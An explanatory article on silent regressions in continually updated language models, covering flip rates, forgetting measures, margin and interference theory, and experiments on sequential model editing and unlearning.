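# Silent regressions in continually updated models, and the retention suites used to catch them

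## What a silent regression is and how it is measured

A silent regression occurs when an update to a machine-learning model makes it lose one kind of ability, but the measures developers watch at the time do not show the loss. In software engineering, a regression is anything that worked before an update and fails after it, and a single failing test is normally enough to reveal one. Regressions are harder to detect in a language model because developers judge it largely by the share of test questions it answers correctly. That share can rise even when the model starts failing many questions it used to answer correctly.

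The problem matters more now that developers rarely treat a model as finished. They fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples), reward it for good answers, correct single facts, release the result and begin again. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of research on sequential training, that each round can erode what earlier rounds established. One round of changes is an update batch, which may be a fine-tuning run, a set of edits or a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts).

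After each batch, the developers run tests grouped into categories. The items in a category test one kind of ability or behaviour, such as unit conversion or refusing dangerous requests, and count together toward one score. Single items are unreliable because a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and one overall score is too coarse. *CASPER* (2026), which proposes a way to choose the regression tests most worth running, uses Ma and colleagues' earlier idea of tracking "slices", which are intermediate groups of related items on which a model should do uniformly well or uniformly badly. If a category mixes two abilities, a gain in one can hide a loss in the other, just as it can in an overall score.

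Developers measure a loss by comparing the updated model with an earlier one, called the reference version. A fixed reference stays the same over many updates, while a rolling reference is always the previous release. If a category's score falls by one point in each of twelve updates, comparing the final model with the original shows the full twelve-point loss, but comparisons with the previous release never show a loss of more than one point.

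A retention suite is a set of tests that developers keep across updates to check whether a new version still does what an earlier one did. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, used a forerunner called a "regression set", which could be an ordinary development set or a collection of critical use cases. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen suite of core workflows and past failures that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. A gate is a rule that blocks or delays an update when specified tests fail. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, sketch one for a coding assistant. Their gate allows an update only if more than 95% of the database code passes its tests, all output in JSON (a data format that other programs read) is valid, and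 the security tests find no violations.

Forgetting is a loss of performance on earlier material caused by later training, whether or not the underlying knowledge is gone. When brief retraining or a different prompt restores the performance, researchers call this spurious forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the drastic form, catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. In this form, training that improves performance on a new task disturbs the internal representations that older tasks depend on, and scores on those tasks drop sharply. Regressions in deployed models can also have other causes. Chishti and colleagues note that behaviour can change because the provider altered a safety policy or the serving system, or through randomness.

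### An average that rises while a category falls

Suppose a retention suite has 2,000 items, 100 of them in a category Z. The developers run it before and after an update and get these counts:

| | Items | Right before | Right after | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category Z | 100 | 90 (90.0%) | 60 (60.0%) | 33 | 3 |
| All other items | 1,900 | 1,520 (80.0%) | 1,558 (82.0%) | 76 | 114 |
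| Whole suite | 2,000 | 1,610 (80.5%) | 1,618 (80.9%) | 109 | 117 |

A developer who looks only at the overall score sees a gain of 0.4 points and misses the 30-point drop on Z. Z makes up 5% of the suite, so its drop takes 1.5 points off the average, while the two-point gain on the other 95% adds 1.9. The overall score would still have risen if Z had dropped by 37 points.

The last two columns count flips. A negative flip is an item that the old version answered correctly and the new version answers wrongly, and a positive flip is the reverse. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) defined both for updates of image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training*. The change in the overall score is positive flips minus negative flips, here 117 − 109 = 8 items, which doesn't show how large either count was. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language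 Models at Scale* that this subtraction is wrong for knowledge because facts are not interchangeable, so learning the name of one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

Some flips happen even when a model is no worse on average. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier, ResNet-152, that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Both labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If each copy alone was right on half of those, replacing one with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images without changing the score. A negative flip rate above zero is therefore weak evidence of a lost ability. Z stands out because 33 of the 109 negative flips are in one twentieth of the suite, which has only 3 positive flips.

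### Two denominators

The negative flip rate has two versions, and authors do not always say which one they mean. Yan and colleagues and Xie and colleagues divide the number of negative flips by all test items, which gives 109/2,000 = 5.45% in the example. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the conditional rate, which divides by only the items the old version got right and gives 109/1,610 = 6.8%. Harmon and colleagues also count over all items, but they call the result forgetting and subtract the flips that lucky guessing would produce.

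The two rates differ by a factor equal to the old version's accuracy. With an old accuracy of 80.5%, the choice between them hardly matters. If the old version had got only 30% right, a rate of 5% of all items would mean that the new version got one in six of those correct answers wrong. The conditional rate is therefore better suited to a user of the old version, who would want to know how much of what worked has stopped working. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which tests language models as judges of search results, reports a conditional rate. With one of its prompts, a newer version of Google's Gemini Flash Lite improved overall but wrongly judged 5.7% of the instances that the older version had judged correctly.

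Neither rate allows for how many flips one should expect from two versions of given accuracy. Yan and colleagues add a relative rate for that purpose:

$$\text{relative rate} = \frac{\text{negative flips as a share of all items}}{\text{old accuracy} \times \text{new error rate}}$$

The denominator is the rate that would result if the two versions made their mistakes independently. For the whole suite, the relative rate is 0.0545/(0.805 × 0.191), or 35%, so items that were right before the update became wrong about a third as often as independence would predict. For Z, it is 0.33/(0.90 × 0.40), or 92%, so having been right before the update made an item only slightly less likely to be wrong after it.

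### The table of scores

Flips compare two versions. For a longer run of updates, the standard record is a table with one row per update and one column per category. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed it for models that learn $T$ tasks one after another. After each task they test the model on all $T$ of them, and $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ once the model has finished learning task $i$. A row is then the state of the model at one moment, and a column is the history of one ability. From the table they derive backward transfer, the average change in each earlier task between the moment the model learned it and the end:

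$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right)$$

A negative value means that later training reduced performance. A deployed model seldom learns a category at a clear moment, so in practice the reference version's score has to replace $R_{j,j}$.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, objected that this formula ignores everything between the two endpoints. Their forgetting measure for task $j$ after round $k$ takes the best earlier score instead:

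$$f_j^k = \max_{l<k} R_{l,j} - R_{k,j}$$

In one example, the model's accuracy on a task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four rounds. The loss measured by backward transfer is 0.2, the drop from the first round to the last. The forgetting measure is 0.3, because it counts the drop from the peak of 0.8.

Both are usually averaged over categories, which brings the same problem back. To extend the example of the 2,000-item suite, we can divide the other 1,900 items into 19 categories of 100, assume for simplicity that those 19 categories move together, and treat the update above as the third of three.

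| Version | Z | Each of the other 19 | Mean of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference version | 84 | 78 | 78.3 |
| After update 1 | 94 | 79 | 79.75 |
| After update 2 | 90 | 80 | 80.5 |
| After update 3 | 60 | 82 | 80.9 |

The last step in Z's column is a cliff, a large fall between two successive evaluations after little or no visible change. The fall is 24 points against the fixed reference, 30 against the last release and 34 against the best earlier score. But the averages over the 20 categories are +2.6 points for backward transfer from the reference version and −0.2 for forgetting. Anyone who reads only those averages would conclude that the model has forgotten nothing. A category that improves counts as negative forgetting, so 19 gains of two points each are enough to cancel a loss of 34. Reporting the worst category beside the mean makes the loss visible and requires no extra testing.

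Reporting the worst category does not reveal losses that are offset by gains in the same column. A category that loses 20 items and gains 20 others shows no change on either measure, which is a reason to keep the item-level results as well as the table. Rows can also be too far apart to show closely when a loss began. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato mention testing more often than once per task, which turns each column into a learning curve and narrows down when the loss started.

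Papers use "backward transfer" for different measures, so scores reported under that name may not be comparable. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) uses it for the plain average of the scores on earlier tasks, with no subtraction, so a high value may mean only that the model is accurate. Harmon and colleagues use it for the share of items that go from wrong to right, which is never negative and so cannot show harm.

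### Three ways a loss stays silent

Averages can also hide losses in current commercial models, as they do in the worked example. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested three successive OpenAI models 50 times on each of 900 public test items to distinguish lasting changes from random variation. The average on an instruction-following benchmark rose by 1.9 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but the item results show that the success rate fell on 8.3% of its items by at least 20 points, and by more than chance would explain. This figure counts single items, and losses on scattered items are less worrying than losses on 33 items from one category, but the overall score would have looked the same in either case.

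A loss can also occur in a category that no test covers, and then regrouping the results will not reveal it. Chishti and colleagues wrote their 25 trial prompts by hand, based on the failures they anticipated, and they concede that this gives no principled guarantee of coverage. Testers of ordinary code have recognised criteria for how much of a program their tests exercise, but there is no agreed equivalent for requests in natural language.

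Coverage depends on the scoring rule as well as on the questions. Xu and Wu scored the same instruction-following answers under a strict rule and a loose one that ignored surface differences in format. From GPT-5.5 to its successor GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. Even with the right questions, a team that scored loosely would have missed a change that could break any program relying on the exact format. Items that the reference version already got wrong can't reveal a regression either, because their scores cannot fall. Harmon and colleagues therefore report forgetting alongside its maximum possible value, the share of items the model could truly answer beforehand.

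Finally, an update can damage a model without yet changing any of its answers. Suppose the model gives the correct option on a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.90 before an update and 0.45 after it, with the next most likely option now at 0.40. The model still picks the correct option, but its margin (the correct option's lead over the next most likely one) has shrunk to 0.05. All the measures described so far are based on counts of right and wrong answers, so none of them would detect this change.

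Finding such damage requires looking at the models' probabilities. Xie and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, as a "soft" counterpart to the flip count. Sheng and Lu measure what they call likelihood drift. In one version, both models assign a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in the old model's answer, and the drift is positive if the new model gives that answer a lower probability than the old model did.

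How much warning these signals give is uncertain. Sheng and Lu tried several of them on five updates within families of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and no signal was best across all tasks or updates. The new model's confidence predicted flips best on multiple-choice questions, while likelihood drift and related measures added most on harder mathematics and code. Sheng and Lu tested whether the signals predicted flips at the same update, so it remains unclear whether drift at one update predicts a loss several updates later. Calculating these signals requires access to the model's internal values, which providers of closed commercial models do not expose, so a company that rents such a model cannot use them.

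## Theory: why damage can stay hidden and then show all at once

Repeated updates can reduce a model's margins long before any answer changes. A threshold model explains why this steady decline can look sudden on a test, but not why an ability that nobody meant to change would decline at all. New training may push the weights in a direction that hurts the old ability, or the weights that new training never uses may shrink.

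### Thresholds

An answer stays right as long as its margin, the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the highest-scoring wrong option, is above zero. Logits are the raw scores that a model computes before it converts them into probabilities. A margin of 3 makes the correct option about 20 times as probable as that wrong option.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the margins in a category follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.8. Each update batch lowers the mean by 0.5 and leaves the spread alone. Accuracy after $k$ batches is the share of the distribution that still lies above zero:

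$$A_k = \Phi\!\left(\frac{3 - 0.5k}{0.8}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the result, with two other spreads for comparison.

| Batches | Mean margin | Accuracy, spread 0.8 | Accuracy, spread 0.2 | Accuracy, spread 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.3% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 99.4% | 100.0% | 84.1% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 97.0% | 100.0% | 77.3% |
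| 4 | 1.0 | 89.4% | 100.0% | 69.1% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 73.4% | 99.4% | 59.9% |
| 6 | 0.0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Each batch lowers the average margin by 0.5. But with a spread of 0.8, the first two batches together lower accuracy by 0.6 points, and the sixth alone lowers it by 23. If the category has 100 items, a developer should expect less than one wrong answer after two batches and would probably notice nothing until the third or fourth. The average margin of those 100 items has a standard error of only 0.08, so a drop of 0.5 would stand out after the first batch.

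How sudden the loss looks depends on how much the items' margins vary. If all the items have nearly the same margin, they fail together, and the category's accuracy drops from 99.4% to 50% in one batch. If the margins vary widely, accuracy falls from the start, so the damage is visible early. Real margins need not follow a normal distribution, and real batches will not all do equal damage. The theoretical model therefore shows that steady damage can cause a sudden drop in accuracy, but it can't be used to determine whether a particular drop arose that way.

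*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the general form of the argument. It defines a pass-or-fail ability as the probability that a hidden continuous score $Z$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The distribution of $Z$ can shift smoothly while that probability changes sharply. The margin model is the case where $Z$ is the margin and $\tau$ is zero.

The idea became prominent in a dispute about gains in ability. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities" that were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. When they replotted the results with continuous measures such as cross-entropy (the negative log-probability of the correct text), they found mostly smooth curves, according to the summary in *Evidence of Phase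 Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). They conceded that some discontinuities might be genuine. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that they claimed continuous measures make the change more predictable, without objecting to accuracy as such. A developer watching for regressions needs that predictability.

The main reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, and tested them on 12 datasets. On four of the datasets, models scored at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. For two of those four, the multiple-choice exam sets MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also tracked the probability of the correct option. It began to rise at the same point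 as accuracy, so the scoring rule had not created the threshold. Another continuous measure, the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities), improved before the threshold, but they argue that this need not mean the models were getting better at the task.

Other work also suggests that some jumps may be real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* reports discontinuous behaviour in continuous internal measures of small models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that some jumps disappear under continuous measures but others remain, for example where training runs that differ only in random seed split into two distinct groups.

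These findings bear only indirectly on regressions, because they concern models that are gaining abilities. Du and colleagues found that performance stays flat at chance and then climbs gradually. If models lost abilities along the same path in reverse, performance would decline gradually to chance, and a developer could see the decline from the beginning. But nobody in this dispute tested whether models lose abilities that way.

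If a loss is of the smooth kind, margins or log-probabilities can reveal it before accuracy does. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on 50,000 maths problems with worked solutions, then gave it MMLU questions with an instruction to return only A, B, C or D. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.1% under a scoring rule that accepted the right letter even when the reply broke the format, but the probability that a reply would begin with one of the four letters fell from 0.981 to 0.399.

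That is a warning only relative to lenient accuracy, because a strict format test would also have caught the change. The share of replies that broke the instruction rose from 11% to 64%. With the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, nearly every reply already broke the format after ordinary fine-tuning, so the score on a strict test could hardly fall further. When Ren and colleagues raised the learning rate fivefold, the letters' probability still dropped, from 0.201 to 0.118, and accuracy fell from 47.9% to 35.7%. But these were separate training runs, not successive updates, so they do not show that a falling probability predicts a later loss.

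The choice of continuous measure also matters. With only two options, a fall in the margin from 3 to 2.5 lowers the correct option's probability only from 95% to 92%, so the probability changes little when an early warning would be most useful. Averages over tokens can be worse. If an answer has 20 tokens that must all be right, and each is independently right with probability 0.99, the whole answer is right 82% of the time. If the probability per token falls to 0.95, the whole answer is right only 36% of the time, but a developer who watched only the token average would see a drop of four percentage points.

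### Interference

The steady decline is an assumption of the margin model. It happens partly because a language model's abilities share the same weights, so a training step that improves one answer usually changes others.

Write $\theta$ for the weights, $L_{\text{new}}$ for the loss (the error that training reduces) on the update's data, $L_{\text{old}}$ for the loss on an old category, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. A step of plain gradient descent changes the weights by $\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}$. To first order, the old loss then changes by

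$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta + \Delta\theta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \Delta\theta = -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

A gradient points in the direction in which its loss rises fastest. When the gradients for the new task and the old category point broadly the same way, their inner product is positive, and a step that improves the new task also improves the old category. When they are at right angles, the step leaves the old category unaffected. When their inner product is negative, the step raises the old category's loss. This follows from calculus and holds for any network, provided the step is small.

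Nothing in the formula limits the harm if the batch contains no items from the old category. Suppose instead that a share $\alpha$ of the batch does come from it. The change becomes

$$-\eta\left[(1-\alpha)\,\nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{old}}\rVert^2\right]$$

The second term always lowers the old loss, and it usually grows as performance on the old category worsens, because a larger error produces a larger gradient. If the two gradients have equal length and a cosine of −0.1, one old item in every eleven training items is enough to cancel the harm. With $\alpha = 0$ the correcting term disappears, and the loss on the old category can rise without affecting training.

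Small changes in loss add up to serious damage only if most of them are in the same direction. If each of 10,000 steps raises the loss on old data by 0.0001, the total increase is 1, whereas changes of the same size with random signs typically add up to a change of about 0.01. The margin model's constant drop of 0.5 per batch therefore assumes that successive batches conflict consistently with the old category, as they might if a developer kept fine-tuning on one style of data.

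Ren and colleagues distinguish "collision", in which a few training tokens strongly contradict what the model confidently predicts, from "erosion", in which many weak conflicts all push in one direction. In their example of erosion, worked maths solutions make openings such as "To solve this" slightly more likely and a bare A, B, C or D less likely. To test the distinction, they skipped the training tokens that produced the largest errors. This protected the model's general abilities more as the learning rate rose, but it hardly changed the probability of the four letters. No single token had caused the drop in that probability, so filtering out extreme training examples would not have prevented it.

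They then changed the labels in the maths data from "Question" and "Answer" to "Problem" and "Result". If erosion depends on how closely the training prompts resemble the test prompts, this should protect questions in the original format, and it partly did. For Qwen3-4B, the letters' probability in the original format was 0.588 after training, compared with 0.399 without the relabelling, and the model learned the maths equally well. In the new format, the probability fell to 0.201. A retention suite that tested only the original format would have shown only the milder loss.

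In these experiments, the first-order formula's predictions stayed very close to the measured effect of single steps throughout a fine-tuning run. Ren and colleagues also derived an approximation from the formula that avoids computing gradients, but it was less reliable. Before fine-tuning began, it often got the sign of an interaction wrong, so its predictions could show harm as help or help as harm, although it improved greatly within the first 100 steps. Using it to screen a batch in advance would therefore require a short trial run first.

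But developers rarely use plain gradient descent. The common optimiser AdamW rescales each weight's step based on its past gradients, which makes the inner product a weighted one and can reverse its sign. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory covers one step at a time. They have no theorem for a whole training run, so they extrapolate from single steps to accumulated damage and support this with experiments.

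The first-order term is also least informative for a category that the model has mastered. There the old loss is near its minimum, so its gradient is close to zero and the next term in the expansion takes over:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. At a minimum this term cannot be negative, so a step can raise the old loss or leave it alone but cannot lower it. The loss grows with the square of the distance moved, which means that ten equal batches in the same direction do about a hundred times the damage of one. Thus even a continuous measure such as the loss can start out almost flat. The approximation fails once the weights have moved far enough for $H$ itself to change.

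### Decay of what training does not exercise

Interference occurs only when new data conflict with an old ability, but weights may also deteriorate because new data do not involve them. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account, describing a network's knowledge in terms of features. A feature is a pattern in the input, such as curvature in an image. A layer of the network encodes the feature as a vector $\phi_i$ with a direction and a length, and later layers recover it with a readout tuned to that vector.

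Training can rotate the vector or change its length, and either can cause forgetting. A rotation may bring the vector closer to the vectors of other features, so that the layer confuses them. A shorter vector gives a weaker signal, which Masip and colleagues call fading. Or the vector may remain perfectly distinct while the readout stays tuned to its old position. That last kind of loss is recoverable, because adjusting the readout restores the performance, and it would therefore count as spurious forgetting. Later layers cannot restore a feature that has become indistinct. Masip and colleagues measure distinctness by the feature's allocated capacity:

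$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2}$$

Capacity is 1 when a feature's vector is at right angles to all the others, and smaller when they overlap.

They prove their main theorem for a toy model that encodes known features and combines them into a prediction with a single linear probe $w$. Training on a new task B changes the vector of feature $i$, on average, by

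$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\left(\sum_j \gamma_j\,\Sigma_{ij} - \beta_i\right) w$$

Here $\gamma_j$ is how strongly the probe relies on feature $j$, $\Sigma_{ij}$ is how much features $i$ and $j$ are active together in the new data, and $\beta_i$ is how well feature $i$ predicts the new target. If feature $i$ never appears in the new data, both terms in the bracket are zero, so plain gradient descent does not change its vector. The features at risk are those that appear in the new data but predict the opposite of what they did before, or no longer predict anything.

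Simulations with 80 features in 20 dimensions supported this. Tasks with entirely separate features caused almost no forgetting. When tasks shared all their features, earlier tasks lost on average 36% of their performance if the old features were uninformative for the new task, 33% if they had the opposite meaning and 21% if they had the same meaning. In deeper networks, even tasks with separate features caused some forgetting, apparently because the feature vectors grew longer and the old readouts no longer decoded them correctly.

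Weight decay removes the protection in a different way. It is a common training setting that multiplies weights by a number slightly below 1 at every step to keep them small. A direction that receives no gradient has nothing to offset this, so after $n$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$ its length is

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\eta\lambda n}$$

of what it was. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, the direction shrinks to about 37% in 100,000 steps.

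Under the margin model, this kind of fading could cause a late error. Suppose the correct option's score of 5 depends entirely on a fading feature, while a rival's score stays at 2 because training continues to use it. At the same settings, the answer is still right after 90,000 steps but wrong after about 92,000. Fading also makes overlap worse. A feature whose vector has a cosine of 0.3 with one other vector of equal length starts with a capacity of 0.92. If the feature's vector shrinks to 37% of its length and the other vector stays the same, the feature's capacity drops to 0.60.

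These figures come from arithmetic, and it is uncertain whether real models lose abilities this way. Masip and colleagues state that weight decay makes inactive features fade, but they do not test this. They observed fading when they trained a small image model on five tasks in sequence, and realigning the readout recovered much of the accuracy for only one task. But they had set weight decay to zero, and the important features of each task remained active in later ones, so conflicting use of the features is a more likely cause than disuse. They call these results preliminary.

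The effect of weight decay also depends on the number of steps. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1 shrinks an unused direction by only 0.1%, and a hundred such runs shrink it by about 10%. Decay is therefore a more plausible danger in long continued training than in a series of small updates. Even in long training, directions that receive no gradient may be rare, because features in a crowded network share weights.

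Ren and colleagues found a related change in the output layer, the final matrix $W$ that turns a model's internal state into a score for every token. During training, error signals pass back through the same matrix to reach the rest of the network. They measured how much of a task's error signal $g$ gets through:

$$R = \text{average of } \frac{\lVert W^{\top} g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

They trained models on about 100 million tokens of biomedical text from PubMed. $R$ fell for mathematics, programming and general questions, with no comparable decline for biomedical text. In a smaller experiment, they trained a model on mathematics, then programming, then general questions. At each stage, the part of the output layer associated with the current task grew stronger, while the parts for the other tasks weakened, including tasks the model had already learned.

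This narrowing slowed new learning. Later checkpoints from the biomedical run took longer to learn the three unrelated tasks, and restoring the original output layer recovered part of the lost speed. Across models and tasks, the settings where $R$ fell most tended to benefit most from this reset, with a rank correlation of 0.83. These results suggest that a model could pass its whole retention suite and still be harder to retrain if a category failed later. They don't establish that the models had become worse at anything they could already do.

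The cause of the narrowing is unsettled. Ren and colleagues prove that $R$ must fall for a task if each step shrinks the output layer slightly and the new data's error signals barely overlap with that task's. Weight decay would cause such shrinkage, but their models narrowed almost identically with a decay of 0.1 and with none. They propose that the output layer has a limited budget, so it can grow in some directions only by shrinking in others, and they leave the origin of that limit open.

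## Training experiments in which damage appears late

In theory, steady damage can stay hidden until late in a series of updates, but only experiments can show whether this happens in real training. Researchers have looked for it by updating one model many times and testing it along the way. Most of their models are small or old, and their updates are more uniform than a commercial developer's would be. But they know exactly what each update changed and can repeat a single update in isolation.

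### Collapse under sequential editing

Model editing changes individual facts by rewriting a small part of a model's weights. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes weights in a single layer, while MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) spreads the change over several. Most early evaluations tested a model after a single edit. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) examines what happens as edits accumulate.

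Gupta and colleagues edited two open models, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion). They drew four random samples of 1,000 statements from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false statements, and inserted each sample one statement at a time. No sample changed the same subject twice, so no edit contradicted an earlier one. An edit succeeded if the model gave the new statement a higher probability than the one it replaced. They also calculated a neighbourhood score, which falls when an edit changes the model's predictions about similar subjects. They checked whether earlier edits survived, and about every ten edits they tested the model on four language tasks, such as paraphrase detection, with 200 examples each.

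With ROME, almost 100% of new edits succeeded until a breaking point, which came between about 100 and 1,000 edits. Before that point, the neighbourhood score fell steadily, the model slowly lost earlier edits, and its results on the language tasks declined. Then a single edit, which Gupta and colleagues call a disabling edit, destroyed both the earlier edits and the model's ability to do the language tasks. A developer who measured only whether new edits succeeded would have had no warning.

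The collapse was caused by a single disabling edit, not by accumulated damage crossing a threshold. When Gupta and colleagues applied a disabling edit to a fresh model as its first edit, the model still collapsed. On average, one disabling edit moved the edited layer $3.339 \times 10^{-4}$ away from its original weights, adjusted for the layer's size, while a normal edit moved it $8.156 \times 10^{-7}$. The disabling edit's shift was about 410 times as large, although they describe the difference as three orders of magnitude.

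Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced these huge steps to the method's published code. ROME represents the phrase it is editing, such as "The president of the USA is", by a vector called a key. To make the edit hold in different contexts, it averages the keys of several copies of the phrase combined with random text. The intended change to the weights $W$ is

$$\Delta = (v - Wk)\,\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

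where $k$ is the averaged key, $v$ is the vector for the new answer and $C$ summarises the keys that the layer normally receives. In some places the code used the key of the plain phrase, $k_0$, instead of the average, which made the denominator $k^{\top}C^{-1}k_0$. With the same key on both sides, the denominator is a kind of squared length and always positive. With two different keys it can come close to zero, and dividing by it then produces an enormous update.

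GPT-J went through 5,000 edits in sequence without collapsing when the averaged key was used throughout. At the end, 97.9% of the edits succeeded, compared with 62.4% under the original code. But the gradual damage remained. The neighbourhood score was 59.5% after the full sequence, but 80.6% when each of the same edits was made to a fresh copy of the model. A model equally likely to rank the neighbouring fact above or below the inserted one would score about 50%. *Rebuilding ROME* also reports that performance on other tasks still degrades when the number of edits is large.

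Gupta and colleagues made 2,000 edits to GPT-J with the model-editing method MEMIT and saw catastrophic forgetting begin after about 1,400. The edit that triggered it did no such damage when they applied it first to a fresh model, so the earlier edits must have contributed. As the edits accumulated, GPT-J largely kept its scores on four language tasks, but its neighbourhood score, which measures whether edits leave related facts unchanged, fell continuously. GPT2-XL lost the ability to detect paraphrases long before it collapsed. Whether a developer would have noticed the damage therefore depended on which tests they ran.

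Later studies link this kind of collapse to the size of the edited weights. In *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025), thousands of MEMIT edits to Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, increased the norm (overall size) of the edited layers to more than ten times its original value, while the layers around them did not change. With a newer editor, AlphaEdit, the norm doubled. The paper found that the norm rose after every edit. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found the same steady growth when ordinary fine-tuning was confined to the edited layers, so the editing formulas are not the only cause.

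The norm can grow as a model collapses without causing the collapse, so a better test is to hold the norm down and see whether the model lasts longer. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) does this and finds that degradation begins more than four times later on average. Many existing editing methods degrade the model within a few thousand sequential edits. The anchored version went through 19,086 edits from one dataset and 20,877 from another, one at a time, without clear degradation.

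Some editors even become more stable as edits accumulate. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) studies several that share a normalisation step and finds that early edits make later ones more stable, in runs of 20,000 edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The updates stay limited in size and become nearly orthogonal, so by the interference formula they should hardly affect each other. These runs applied the edits in 200 batches of 100, which is an easier schedule than 20,000 separate updates.

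Much of the original claim of a sudden collapse therefore no longer holds, because ROME's collapse after a few hundred edits was largely due to a coding error. Accumulated edits can cause a real collapse, as they did with MEMIT, but the timing depends on the editor, and some editors showed no collapse in tests of about 20,000 edits. For ROME and MEMIT, the slow damage to neighbouring facts is better established than the sudden collapse, since it appeared with both and persisted after the code was fixed.

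### Removals that damage what comes next

MEMIT's collapse shows that earlier updates can change the effect of a later one, and unlearning is a clearer case. Unlearning trains a model to lose specified material, such as private data or copyrighted text, while keeping everything else. Removal requests tend to arrive over months. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied sequences of such requests with two open models, Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B.

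The researchers' main dataset, TOFU, contains questions and answers about fictional authors. Each of five update batches was meant to remove the model's knowledge of four of these authors. One of the methods tested, NPO+RT, lowers the probability of the unwanted answers while continuing to train on material the model should keep. Before each removal, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the answers about to be removed. These probabilities had already fallen substantially, although no batch had yet targeted those authors. A developer who tested the model only on the authors removed so far would have missed this damage.

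If a developer then applies the next removal at full strength to material the model has already half forgotten, it overshoots and damages knowledge the model should keep. Wuerkaixi and colleagues call this cascading degradation. The table gives their utility score, which combines several tests of retained knowledge, for Phi-1.5 under NPO+RT and DPO+RT. DPO+RT trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know".

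| Batches removed | Utility, NPO+RT | Loss in this batch | Utility, DPO+RT | Loss in this batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.524 | | 0.524 | |
| 1 | 0.482 | 0.041 | 0.504 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.447 | 0.035 | 0.443 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 0.381 | 0.066 | 0.360 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.309 | 0.073 | 0.341 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.184 | 0.125 | 0.336 | 0.005 |

Under NPO+RT, the fifth batch did three times as much damage as the first, even though it ran at one sixteenth of the original learning rate. Wuerkaixi and colleagues had halved the rate after each batch to prevent a collapse. Under DPO+RT, the third batch did the most damage and later batches did almost none. Sequential unlearning therefore causes growing damage with some methods but not with others.

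A longer sequence also removes more material, which could cause damage by itself. To rule this out, Wuerkaixi and colleagues removed each batch from a fresh copy of the model, as thoroughly as in the sequence, and utility fell less. Removing all the batches together also did much less damage than removing them one after another, so the damage depended on applying the updates in sequence as well as on their content.

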